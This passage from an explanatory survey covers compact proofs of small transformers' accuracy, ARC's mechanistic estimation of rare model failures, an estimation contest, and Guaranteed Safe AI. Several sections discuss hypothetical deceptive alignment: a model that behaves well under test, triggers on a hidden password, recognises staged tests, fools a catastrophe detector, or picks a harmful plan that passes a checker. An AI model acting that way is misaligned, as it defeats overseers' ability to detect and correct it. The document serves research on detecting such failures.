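| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention table | 2²² | 67.5% |
| The same, without multiplying out the attention matrices | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

On a network this small, the last two proofs take no less computation than the plain sub-cubic one. As the network gets larger, though, the computation they need to handle attention grows more slowly.

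### Results from 755 networks and 102 proofs

Gross and colleagues used 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 variants of the sub-cubic one. They trained the 151 networks from different random starting points, then trained another 604 on lists of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For lists of 20, the cubic proof took under two minutes to guarantee an accuracy of at least 88.4 percent. Brute force would have taken about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3.

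They measured understanding by counting the values a proof has to look up instead of deriving from the explanation. Brute force leaves about a billion values unexplained, one for each of 64 possible answers to each of 16.8 million inputs. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000, and the sub-cubic ones leave between 4,000 and 8,000. Shorter proofs therefore correlated with more understanding, but the measure partly guarantees this, because a proof that enumerates less has fewer values left to explain.

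Proofs that simplify the attention table tended to give tighter bounds for networks whose table really was close to rank one. In the clearest case, this closeness accounted for 41 percent of the variation in tightness. An explanation that fits the network better therefore gives a tighter bound, even when the proofs are equally long.

Across all 102 strategies, however, the proofs that used more understanding gave looser bounds. Those proofs are also much shorter, and shortening a proof usually discards detail. Within each type of proof, a more accurate explanation still tightened the bound.

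### Structureless noise

Much of the loss in the shortest proofs comes from errors that hardly matter in practice. Suppose we add up a hundred errors, each either +0.1 or −0.1. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 1 in size. But a proof that uses only the size of each error has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives 10. With n errors, the typical total grows with √n and the worst case with n.

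Multiplying matrices makes this much worse. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices. After the program removes the main patterns from each matrix, the remainder looks like random numbers, which Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. Each score in the product of these remainders is a sum of 32³ (32,768) small terms. If their signs were random, the sum would typically be about 181 times the size of one term, but in the worst case it is 32,768 times that size.

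Gross and colleagues compared several upper bounds on how much this noise could raise one number's score relative to another's in the network they studied most closely. For comparison, increasing a number by one raises its score by about 7.

| Method | Limit |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four matrices and look | 1.85 |
| Multiply some, and assume the worst for the rest | 5.67 |
| Multiply none, and assume the worst at each step | 97 |
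| Use only the overall size of each matrix | 2,732 |

So the actual noise can't make the network output a smaller number. A proof that limits the noise only to 97 can't rule this out when the largest number leads the next largest by less than about 14. Only a little over a third of random inputs have a larger lead, which is close to the 31.6 percent in the earlier table. Noise of 2,732 could outweigh a lead of almost 400, so a proof with that limit establishes nothing about inputs whose numbers only go up to 63.

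Filan asked why one shouldn't just multiply the matrices. Gross agreed that this doesn't take much computation, even in large networks. But when there are ReLUs or other nonlinear steps between the matrices, the proof has to account for how those steps might interact, which takes nearly as much computation as running the network on every input.

The noise isn't entirely random either. When Gross and colleagues replaced the leftover entries with random ones of similar size, the first figure in the table fell to about 1.31, roughly four standard deviations below the real figure. They suspect that training tolerates larger errors among large numbers because close comparisons are less common there.

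Gross described a harder version of the problem to Filan, in which the interference comes from parts of the network that can't be removed because they do something useful elsewhere. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so thousands of features can share the same neurons with little interference. But proving that the interference is small for 10,000 features by comparing every pair takes about 50 million comparisons, and no general method is known that needs little computation.

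One possible remedy is to retrain the network to shrink the noise, and Gross was advising projects on this in 2025. Filan suggested checking a random sample of the leftover entries, which would turn the proof into a statistical guarantee. Gross thought this promising but had not worked out the details. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the original work, is developing estimates that don't assume the worst about noise. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists for why the errors don't accumulate, so a better theorem-prover may not help.

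### Addition on a clock face

Most real networks have ReLU layers, which the number-picking transformer lacks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies small transformers with a ReLU layer. These transformers add two numbers from 0 to 58, wrapping around to 0 after 58. Earlier researchers had found that such a network represents numbers as angles and that the ReLU layer doubles an angle, but they established the doubling by running the network on every input.

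Yip and colleagues worked out how the layer does it. Each neuron has its own angle φ, and its contribution to the score of an answer c is like a thin rectangle under a curve. For inputs a and b, the rectangles together approximate the area

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

with φ running once around the circle and k a frequency that the network learned. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum.

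A proof can then bound the difference between the rectangles and the true area using the steepness of the curve and the gaps between the neurons' angles, without running the layer on all 3,481 pairs of inputs. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the angles for one frequency were on average 0.054 radians apart. If they were evenly spaced, the error would be at most about 13 percent of the peak, but they are uneven, so the actual bound is looser.

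The computation needed for the bound grows only in proportion to the number of weights. Yip and colleagues also found that their explanation held for another 150 transformers. However, the bound limits only the error in one layer's output, so it doesn't guarantee the accuracy of the whole network. The work is still good evidence that looking for short proofs can produce new understanding, which Gross and colleagues admit their own proofs did not provide.

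A theorem about ideal networks is easier to prove than one about a trained network, but it establishes less. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that certain ReLU networks built from cosine or square waves almost surely reach perfect accuracy on the same kind of task as their hidden layer grows without limit. To apply this result to a trained network, one would still have to bound how far its weights are from the ideal ones.

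### Deciding between rival explanations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) addresses that problem for networks that combine rearrangements. Five objects can be put in order in 120 ways. The network reads two rearrangements, x and y, and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both. Two earlier research teams had studied such networks and reached different conclusions about which algorithm they use.

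Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed. In their idealised version of the network, the score of an answer z depends only on the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x⁻¹ undoes x and y⁻¹ undoes y. For the correct answer, this combination always leaves everything in place. The correct answer therefore has the same lead for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, so a program needs to calculate that lead only once. The program then bounds how far the trained network's scores are from the ideal ones. For example, if the ideal lead is 5 and no score is off by more than 2, the correct answer still leads by at least 1.

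This proof ran three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks that Wu and colleagues trained. They could not derive a useful bound from either of the earlier explanations alone. That is evidence against those explanations, but it is weaker than the evidence a successful proof gives for the new one, because a better mathematician might have derived a useful bound from them. For the other 55 percent of networks, a low bound could also mean either that the explanation is wrong or only that the proof is loose.

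The result matters because it gave researchers a way to compare explanations without relying on which one sounds more convincing. The threefold saving itself has no practical value, because a computer can run the network on all 14,400 inputs almost instantly.

### A guarantee or a yardstick

Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to get guarantees and turned into a way of measuring interpretability, because proofs were so hard to get. The paper presents compact proofs as a measure of understanding and doesn't claim to have solved the problem of scaling interpretability. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also treats them as a test of explanations that researchers have found by other methods.

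Such a test would be most useful if AI systems start to produce explanations faster than people can check them. Gross gave the example of OpenAI's use of a language model to label the neurons of another model. A system rewarded for convincing labels may learn to produce ones that sound right but are wrong. It can't cheat a test based on sound proofs in this way, because a wrong explanation only makes the bound worse.

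However, a correct explanation can get a poor bound because of noise that has almost no effect on the network. The score also depends on skill at writing proofs. Moving the shared term doubled the guarantee of the sub-cubic proof without noticeably changing the number of unexplained values. Gross and colleagues used their knowledge of the network to choose that trick, but someone with the same knowledge who hadn't thought of it would have received half the score.

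For most purposes, the existing proofs give weaker guarantees than sampling. The networks that read 20 numbers are about 99.5 percent accurate. Testing such a network on five thousand random inputs would typically show, with 99 percent confidence, that its accuracy is above 99 percent, while the proof guarantees 88.4 percent. The proof's advantage is that it divides the inputs into cases and settles many of them completely, so its results for those cases hold even if an attacker picks the input. Gross expects the same of compact proofs in general, since they nearly always begin by splitting the inputs into cases.

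The main obstacles to a guarantee for a large model are the noise, the number of layers and the specification. The slides for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) list exponential growth with the number of layers as an open problem. The specification is an obstacle because nobody can write down the right answer to most requests people make of a language model, as they can for picking the largest number.

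In 2025 Gross was working on a method that might suit larger networks. It uses a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activations in all layers at once as a combination of a few features from a long list. The proof first calculates how accurate the model would be if the crosscoder were perfect, then bounds the effect of the crosscoder's errors. To avoid doing this for every input, it treats the features separately and checks how much each pair interferes. With 100,000 features there are about five billion pairs, so the method would save work only if there were more inputs than that. Gross told Filan that he had found no fundamental obstacle to scaling, but he was describing a plan and reported no bounds from it.

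### Whether the understanding could improve models

Any effect of these proofs on capability would come from what researchers learn while finding them. The clearest candidate is knowledge of which parts of a network do nothing. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention scores that depends on position, average accuracy barely changed, going from 99.92 to 99.93 percent. A reliable way to find such parts in a large language model could reduce the compute needed to run it. Retraining a network to remove its noise might have the same effect, or it might lower accuracy.

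Gross pointed out to Filan that a compact proof compresses the work of running the network on a whole set of inputs, and doesn't necessarily compress the network itself. Finding a short proof therefore doesn't necessarily give engineers a smaller or faster network. For example, a crosscoder can shorten the proof even if it has far more features than the network has dimensions. The algorithms found so far are also of little use to anyone building a better model, since finding the largest of four numbers doesn't require a transformer.

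The strongest reason to be careful about publishing this work is that it might be automated. If an AI system could explain large models, and proofs could be used to grade its explanations, people could use the same tool to find hidden dangers or inefficiencies in those models. *Pragmatic AI Safety* found that earlier transparency research had not affected capability, but that is little reassurance about a method that worked this well.

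Secrecy would also harm the safety research. Wu and colleagues could test the two earlier explanations only because both were public, and plausible explanations in interpretability have turned out to be incomplete before. For networks with one layer and a few thousand weights, the benefit of open criticism clearly outweighs the risk. A method that could explain a leading language model well enough to prove things about it would need a separate decision about publication, ideally before its inventors released the code.

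## Estimating rare behaviour without a proof

The shortest proofs about a network give loose bounds mainly because they can't rely on small errors cancelling without proving it, though in practice the errors nearly do cancel. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes assuming that they cancel until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. This gives a mechanistic estimate, which can be far more accurate than a proved bound but comes with no guarantee. ARC hopes to use such estimates to find dangerous behaviour too rare to appear in any test, and eventually to train models that avoid it.

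### Why ARC doesn't expect proofs to scale

In 2024, when the first compact proofs appeared, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) explained in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that it considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof must either assume the worst or show that no hidden pattern makes the errors add up, and mathematicians are generally bad at proving that patterns don't exist. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although no one has found any reason to doubt it.

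A heuristic explanation gives a best guess on the assumption that there are no patterns beyond those already found. For the digits of π, the guess is one tenth for each digit from 0 to 9. That guess would change if someone found a pattern in the digits, whereas a correct proof never needs revising.

ARC therefore gives up any guarantee about how wrong an estimate might be in exchange for more accurate estimates. For the transformer that picks the largest of four numbers, ARC's estimate roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors instead of assuming the worst case. It came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds. Anyone can check this estimate by running the network on every input, which nobody could do for a large language model.

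### Failures that never turn up in samples

The failure ARC worries about most is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing but would pursue other aims given a suitable opportunity. If the opportunity arises on one input in a billion, a million random tests will almost certainly miss it. A capable model might also recognise a staged opportunity as a test. ARC would like to work out the probability of the bad behaviour from the weights, without waiting for an example, which is a case of low probability estimation.

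The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, from November 2025, gives a simple example. Suppose a detector labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each holds on one input in a million, and an analysis of the network suggests that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then about

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to find this out. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million.

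The estimate depends on the assumption that the three conditions are independent, which could be badly wrong. Suppose the model meets all three whenever a prompt contains a certain password, and never otherwise. If one prompt in a million contains the password, each condition still holds on one input in a million, but the probability of a catastrophe is also one in a million. The estimate is then too low by a factor of a trillion, even though the three measurements are unchanged. It is reliable only if the search for connections between the conditions finds dependencies like this one. A proof could overestimate the risk instead, because it would have to allow for a password even in a network that has none.

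### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, ARC chose random sampling as the standard for judging whether an estimate is good enough. It conjectures that, for any kind of network, some mechanistic method can do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation, if the method is given a suitable explanation of the network's structure. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights, and humans don't need to understand it.

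Write M(c, x) for the network's output, where x is a random input and c is a context, such as the topic of a question. The method has to estimate the average output over x for a given c. It has time for about 1/ε² runs of the network, and its error must satisfy

average of (estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × average variance of M(c, x),

where both outer averages are over random contexts. The right-hand side is the squared error one would expect from 1/ε² random samples. The contexts are there to prevent a trick. Without them, the explanation could simply state the answer.

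ARC illustrates the idea with a circuit that reads 100 bits but uses only the first ten. The circuit outputs 1 for 49 percent of the 1,024 possible settings of those ten bits, though simple reasoning about it would suggest 50 percent. Given an explanation that identifies the ten bits, the method can run all 1,024 settings and get the exact answer. If there is time for only 512, it can count the 1s among those and assume that the rest split evenly between 0 and 1. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random samples.

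The conjecture is incomplete because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a mechanistic method as one that never assumes unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Suppose a network has n-bit inputs, a rough analysis suggests an average output of 0, and a hundred test inputs all give 1. A sampler would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic method would estimate it at 100/2ⁿ, counting only the inputs it has checked, until someone supplied a reason for the others to give 1 as well. This makes sense for a model that may behave well only on the inputs people check, although it seems perverse as statistics.

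Even a perfect explanation is useless if nobody can find it, so ARC also conjectures that a second program could track the network's training and write the explanation as training proceeds, in roughly the time that training takes. In the password example, this program would record the link between the three conditions when training created it. ARC estimates that this would roughly double the cost of training, which it considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

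### Counting surprises

An estimate can match the true figure by luck, so ARC also wants to measure how much of a network's behaviour an explanation accounts for. Surprise accounting does this in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss. The total is the surprise of the facts that the explanation relies on plus the surprise of the behaviour once those facts are known.

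ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could have given either answer, so the behaviour carries 256 bits of surprise. One observation is that the last gate is an OR. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE now carries only log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. Further observations concern the two halves of the circuit that feed into this gate:

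| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last row shows that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, and "something or its opposite" is always true. The third row leads to this answer but barely improves on the second, so a search for explanations that makes the total a little smaller at each step could easily miss it.

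Once the total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that went into producing the network, there is no reason to expect a better explanation, and the search can stop. This test may not help with a hidden password, because a failure that nobody has seen leaves no surprise to explain. Partly for this reason, ARC expects to build the explanation alongside training, so that it reflects how the model was selected, including any backdoors.

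### Passing a distribution through a network

ARC's most successful method so far is cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Third-order ones measure features such as lopsidedness. For a bell curve, all cumulants of third order and above are zero. The method starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, ending with the average output.

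Linear layers are the easy part because the averages and covariances of their outputs can be computed exactly. If the inputs have averages m and covariance matrix C, and the layer multiplies them by the weights W, the outputs have averages Wm and covariance matrix WCWᵀ.

The activation is harder, but a single ReLU has a neat formula when its input Y follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Write Y = μ + σT, where T follows the standard bell curve. The ReLU outputs Y when T is above −μ/σ and zero otherwise, so its average is

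∫ (μ + σt) φ(t) dt, with t running from −μ/σ to infinity,

where φ(t) is the height of the standard curve at t. The first term contributes μ times the area above −μ/σ, which is Φ(μ/σ). The second contributes σφ(μ/σ), because tφ(t) is the slope of −φ(t). Therefore

average of ReLU(Y) = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ).

With μ = 1 and σ = 2, this is 0.69 + 0.70, or about 1.40. Applying the ReLU to the average input gives 1, which is too low because it leaves out the spread.

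The toy network from earlier sections, z = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows where the estimate becomes approximate. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. Each ReLU's input then has mean 0 and variance 2, so its average output is 0.564. The sum z has an average of 1.128 and a variance of 1.363, both exact apart from rounding. If another layer computes ReLU(z − 1), its input doesn't follow a bell curve, since z can't be negative. Treating it as if it did gives an average of 0.533, about 1 percent above the true average of 0.526.

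The same bell curve is much less accurate for rare events. It puts the chance that z exceeds 6 at about one in 66,000, while the true chance is about one in 740. An estimate that is excellent for the average can thus understate a risk by a factor of 90, in this case because z is lopsided. Tracking third-order and higher cumulants corrects for such departures from the bell curve, but it takes more computation. A layer with n neurons has about n³ third-order cumulants and n⁴ fourth-order ones, so the method has to drop everything above some order K.

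The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls methods of this type deduction–projection estimators. They calculate one step, simplify the result to keep it manageable, and then calculate the next step. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports that they also roughly match sampling on some problems without neural networks, such as estimating how many solutions a random 3SAT puzzle has.

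### Results for wide random networks

In May 2026 ARC published its first full result for neural networks, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are networks in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. The study used untrained MLPs with independent random weights, and inputs drawn from a standard bell curve. The task was to estimate each output's average over these inputs for one particular set of weights.

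Running a network of width n takes about n² operations per layer, so sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm needs only about n/ε², a factor of n less. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial activations and a fairly small error (ε² at most on the order of 1/n²). It bounds the average error over random weights, so it doesn't limit how wrong the algorithm's estimate for any single network can be.

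The experiments used ReLUs, which the theorem doesn't cover. With 256 neurons per layer and the same amount of computation, the improved versions of the algorithm had a squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower for four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. The algorithms often took longer to run than sampling, because ARC had made little effort to optimise the code.

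The covariance of two different neurons shrinks as the network gets wider, but a neuron's covariance with itself does not. An approximation that is harmless for pairs of different neurons therefore causes an error for single neurons that persists in wide networks. When Wu and colleagues removed the corrections for terms in which the same neuron appears more than once, the error no longer fell with width.

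For rare events, the network's last ReLU was replaced with a test of whether its input exceeds 3, so that the average output became a probability. The algorithm was compared with about 5,700 random samples, which took similar computation. Below a probability of one in 5,700, sampling does worse than guessing zero. The algorithm's typical error was under 30 percent for probabilities a hundred times lower than that threshold, and it beat every other method tested until probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than the threshold.

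An untrained network, however, has no aims or passwords. Its weights are independent by construction, so the assumption of no hidden patterns is correct. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The remaining step is to update the estimate each time training changes the weights. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC expects this to be much harder, because training can make particular high-order cumulants important and the algorithm would need to identify which ones to track.

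### Rare outputs of language models

Estimates for trained models have been less successful. In his Harvard thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), written mostly at ARC, Gabriel Wu tried to estimate the probability that a small language model produces a particular token when that probability is too low for ordinary sampling. Simplified deductive methods did much better than ordinary sampling, but importance sampling, which isn't mechanistic, did better still.

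Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare event likely, then corrects for the change. For example, a standard bell curve exceeds 5 about once in 3.5 million draws. To estimate that rate, one can draw from a curve centred on 5 instead, so that about half the draws exceed 5, and weight each by how likely it was under the original curve relative to the new one. The method works well when a search can find the inputs that cause the event. It fails when the event depends on a password that no search finds, which is the case where ARC most needs an alternative. The thesis therefore does not undermine ARC's main argument, but it does mean that a better tool already existed for rare outputs that someone can find.

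### A trained network with 432 parameters

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released a set of tiny trained networks for testing explanations. *AlgZoo*, the post that introduced them, concentrates on recurrent networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest of these networks has ten parameters and takes two numbers as input. It divides the input plane into six regions and computes a linear function in each. In two of the regions, the weights on the two numbers should be equal, and they are to within about one part in 2,048. ARC calculated from this that the network should be wrong about once in 13,000 inputs, which is very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. The next network has 32 parameters and takes three numbers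 as input. ARC roughly matched sampling on it by using approximate symmetries in the weights.

The method fails on a network with 432 parameters. The network has 16 hidden neurons and picks the second largest of ten numbers with 95.3 percent accuracy. ARC worked out what five of the neurons do. One tracks the largest number so far, and others compute the largest number with one number left out, which is a sensible way to find the second largest. Using this idea, ARC hand-built a network with 22 hidden neurons that reaches 99 percent. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections that ARC couldn't interpret, and the approximation errors grow with each neuron added, so ARC still couldn't estimate the trained network's accuracy.

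ARC wrote that it would consider a mechanistic estimate that matched sampling here a "major research breakthrough". Compact proofs have handled a transformer with about 8,300 parameters, so size alone isn't the obstacle. That transformer has no ReLUs, but the recurrent network passes its state through the same ReLU layer ten times, and the number of cases to consider multiplies with each pass. Matching sampling is also a higher standard than the proofs met, since sampling gives a better figure than the proofs do for the same effort.

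In late May 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* still described estimation for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models". It opened a contest to improve the center's methods for random networks first.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In a contest that ARC ran with the platform AIcrowd, contestants wrote programs that take the weights of a random ReLU network and estimate the average output of each neuron. AIcrowd scored the final-layer estimates by squared error, with a fixed limit on arithmetic operations. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

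In Phase 1, however, where the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, the organisers report in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. One entry, described in skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), ran every network on the same carefully spaced set of inputs and scored 4.2 times better than a random-sampling reference. The method uses no random numbers, but it still infers a network's average from its behaviour on selected inputs, so ARC wouldn't count it as mechanistic.

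Depth is the likely reason. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their squared error is proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the number of neurons in each. With 32 layers of 256 neurons, L/n is 1/8. For Phase 2 the organisers switched to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make methods like ARC's more competitive. This lowers L/n to 1/64, the same as in the four-layer networks where ARC's algorithms had clearly beaten sampling. If the conjecture is right, the switch reduces the squared error by a factor of 512 when K is 3.

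At least one Phase 2 entrant found it best to combine the approaches. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry that takes three quarters of its answer from propagating covariances and one quarter from sampling, and reports a score about 25 percent better than its baseline. Combining the methods makes sense if their errors are unrelated, but the result relies on observed behaviour, which is what ARC most wants to avoid.

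Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, and no final ranking seems to be public as of early December. The published methods may not be the best ones. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, one contestant looked through 1,405 graded entries and found 864 that had scored better than the contestant's own, nearly all without a description. If a sampling method wins on random networks, that would show that the base case of ARC's induction is still incomplete for deep networks, which include language models. It wouldn't refute ARC's principle, since someone may yet find a better mechanistic method.

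### A stronger conjecture fails

ARC also tried to work around its lack of a definition for "mechanistic". After N samples, the squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of these errors over all N is infinite. ARC conjectured that there is always a mechanistic estimator with a finite sum, which would make it slightly better than sampling. Researchers could then have searched for estimators with this purely formal property, a task AI systems are much better at than judging what counts as mechanistic.

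Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported on 4 December 2026, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to the conjecture. The counterexample, which they checked with the proof assistant Lean, disproves one version of the conjecture and makes the main version very likely false. It does not disprove the matching sampling principle, which requires an estimator only to do as well as sampling, and Hilton and colleagues regard it as only a small piece of evidence against that principle. The conjectured property still holds in several special cases. But it would have been an imperfect substitute for a definition of "mechanistic", since methods that spread their test inputs evenly often have the property without being mechanistic.

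The project had taken about a year of one person's work. Hilton and colleagues now think spending that year on it was a mistake, because they could have foreseen that AI would soon be able to settle such a formal question. They have moved more effort to conceptual work, including work on the problem the conjecture was supposed to avoid.

### Training on the estimates

ARC intends to use its estimates for training as well as measurement. Winer describes a four-step plan: watch training to detect structure as it forms, use that structure to improve the estimator, estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower that estimate. Because the estimates change smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can reduce them directly.

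Ordinary training lowers the loss on sampled examples, so an event that never appears among them has no influence on the model. If a dangerous situation arises on one input in a billion, a training set of ten million random inputs has about a 1 percent chance of including it. A mechanistic estimate could account for the danger from the start, so the model might learn to avoid a situation it had never encountered. ARC argues that this matters especially if the situation could become more common after release.

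Experiments have tested the training method only on a very small scale. Wu and colleagues trained a network with eight neurons per layer to imitate a random one with 16 per layer. Training on the estimate worked, but it was slightly less compute-efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this is because their algorithm is reliable only for random weights, and the network's weights stop being random as it learns.

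Gabriel Wu got a more favourable result with a small recurrent network on an algorithmic task. Training the network on estimates of its accuracy often gave higher accuracy than training on cross-entropy, the usual loss, which rewards giving the right answer a high probability. Accuracy measured on a sample gives gradient descent no slope to follow, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes none of the network's answers. An estimate of the accuracy can change smoothly with the weights. In a simplified version of the idea, the right answer's lead over its rival follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, so the accuracy is Φ(μ/σ). With σ = 1, raising μ from 1 to 1.1 raises the accuracy from 84.1 to 86.4 percent, and gradient descent can use that difference.

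This is a tiny capability gain. The verifiers in earlier sections don't change a network's weights, and certified training makes classifiers less accurate. ARC's programme aims to find a new way to train models, which Wu and colleagues hope could match or improve on the efficiency of current training. If it did so for large models, it would be a clear capability externality.

There are good reasons to doubt that the gain would carry over soon. The algorithms need a mathematical description of the inputs, such as a bell curve, and nobody has one for the requests people send to a chatbot. They also need a precise definition of good behaviour. Winer lists both as missing, along with tools for detecting structure during training. Nobody has shown that a method that helps a small recurrent network would also work for a transformer with billions of weights. Even with 432 parameters, ARC's accuracy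 estimates are worse than those from sampling.

Training against an estimate could also make the estimate less accurate. Gradient descent lowers the estimated risk in whatever way is easiest, which could include creating connections that the estimator doesn't account for, like the password in the earlier example. ARC answers that the program monitoring the training would detect such connections as they form and update the explanation. The safety case depends heavily on that program, which so far exists only as a conjecture. A model could also learn to fool the detector that defines a catastrophe, if the model is smarter than the detector. Winer's plan includes an optional tool that would address this by checking whether outputs look good for the right reasons.

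If all of this worked, it could help capabilities as well as safety. Estimates have their largest advantage on rare events, and although most of what a model learns comes from common ones, rare successes are as hard to sample as rare disasters. A model that solves a difficult problem once in a million attempts learns almost nothing from ordinary trial and error, but a good estimate of that tiny probability would let gradient descent raise it. Wu and colleagues name board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments as settings where people can specify both the inputs and the loss exactly. The method would probably first work on a large model in those settings, and developers would have an obvious reason to use it to make the model more capable.

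## Proposals to rest AI safety on proof, and the problem of stating what to prove

ARC gave up on proof because it doesn't expect proofs about large networks ever to work. Other researchers think proof is necessary for AI systems that could get around any test. They hope to make it feasible by designing the systems so that much less has to be proved about the network itself. Their plans require someone to state mathematically what safe behaviour is and how the world works, a difficulty that a faster verifier can't remove.

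### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues gave the name Guaranteed Safe AI to any approach that combines three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier, in a broader sense than a program that checks neural networks, produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. The proof can also concern a probability:

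P(the system violates the specification, according to the world model) ≤ p.

The temperature controller from an earlier section has all three parts. The equation x′ = 1.5x + u is the world model, the limit of 2.5 on the deviation is the specification, and the barrier function supplies the proof.

If a network chooses the actions directly, as it does there, the verifier has to bound the network's outputs, and the proofs about feedback loops described earlier cover only small networks. But a large model can stay outside the proof if it only proposes actions. Suppose a language model plans how much power each generator on a grid will produce tomorrow. A small program checks every plan against the limits of the generators and transmission lines, and switches to a simple backup plan if the proposed one violates them. The guarantee then depends on the checker, the backup and the model of the grid,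 and the language model can be any size. If a plan is too complicated to check directly, designers can require the language model to supply a proof with it, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

This arrangement avoids the problem of scale that limits most of the methods in earlier sections. But it works only for tasks where a program can recognise an acceptable answer. A hostile model could also choose, from the plans that pass, the one that does the most harm in some way the world model leaves out.

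The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) adopted the idea in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme with Dalrymple as its first director. The reading list in ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* includes work on branch and bound for neural networks and on the control of uncertain physical systems. The programme doesn't seem to have produced a guarantee for any advanced general-purpose AI system yet. Interest in the wider field has moved towards computer security. The newsletter that had covered Guaranteed Safe AI announced in *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) that it would focus more explicitly on AI security.

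### Modelling the physical world

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody can describe the physical world precisely enough to extend proofs to it. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their proof ruled out certain bugs but didn't cover the physics of the landing or the possibility of a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50 to about 40 percent.

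Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark have argued for building powerful AI only from provably safe parts. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a commenter who appears to be Omohundro replies that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be proved. The commenter adds that the slow past adoption of formal methods is a poor guide, because both adversaries and the mathematical abilities of AI are about to become much stronger. This is a good answer for locks, chips and programs, which people can redesign, but a poor one for the people who use an AI system, who are also part of its environment.

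A simple inequality shows how much depends on the model. If the proof bounds the probability of a violation by p, and the world model is wrong in some way that matters with probability q, then

P(violation) ≤ p + q.

If p is one in a billion and q is 5 percent, the total is still about 5 percent. Only judgement and experiment can lower q, and engineers have decades of both for a grid.

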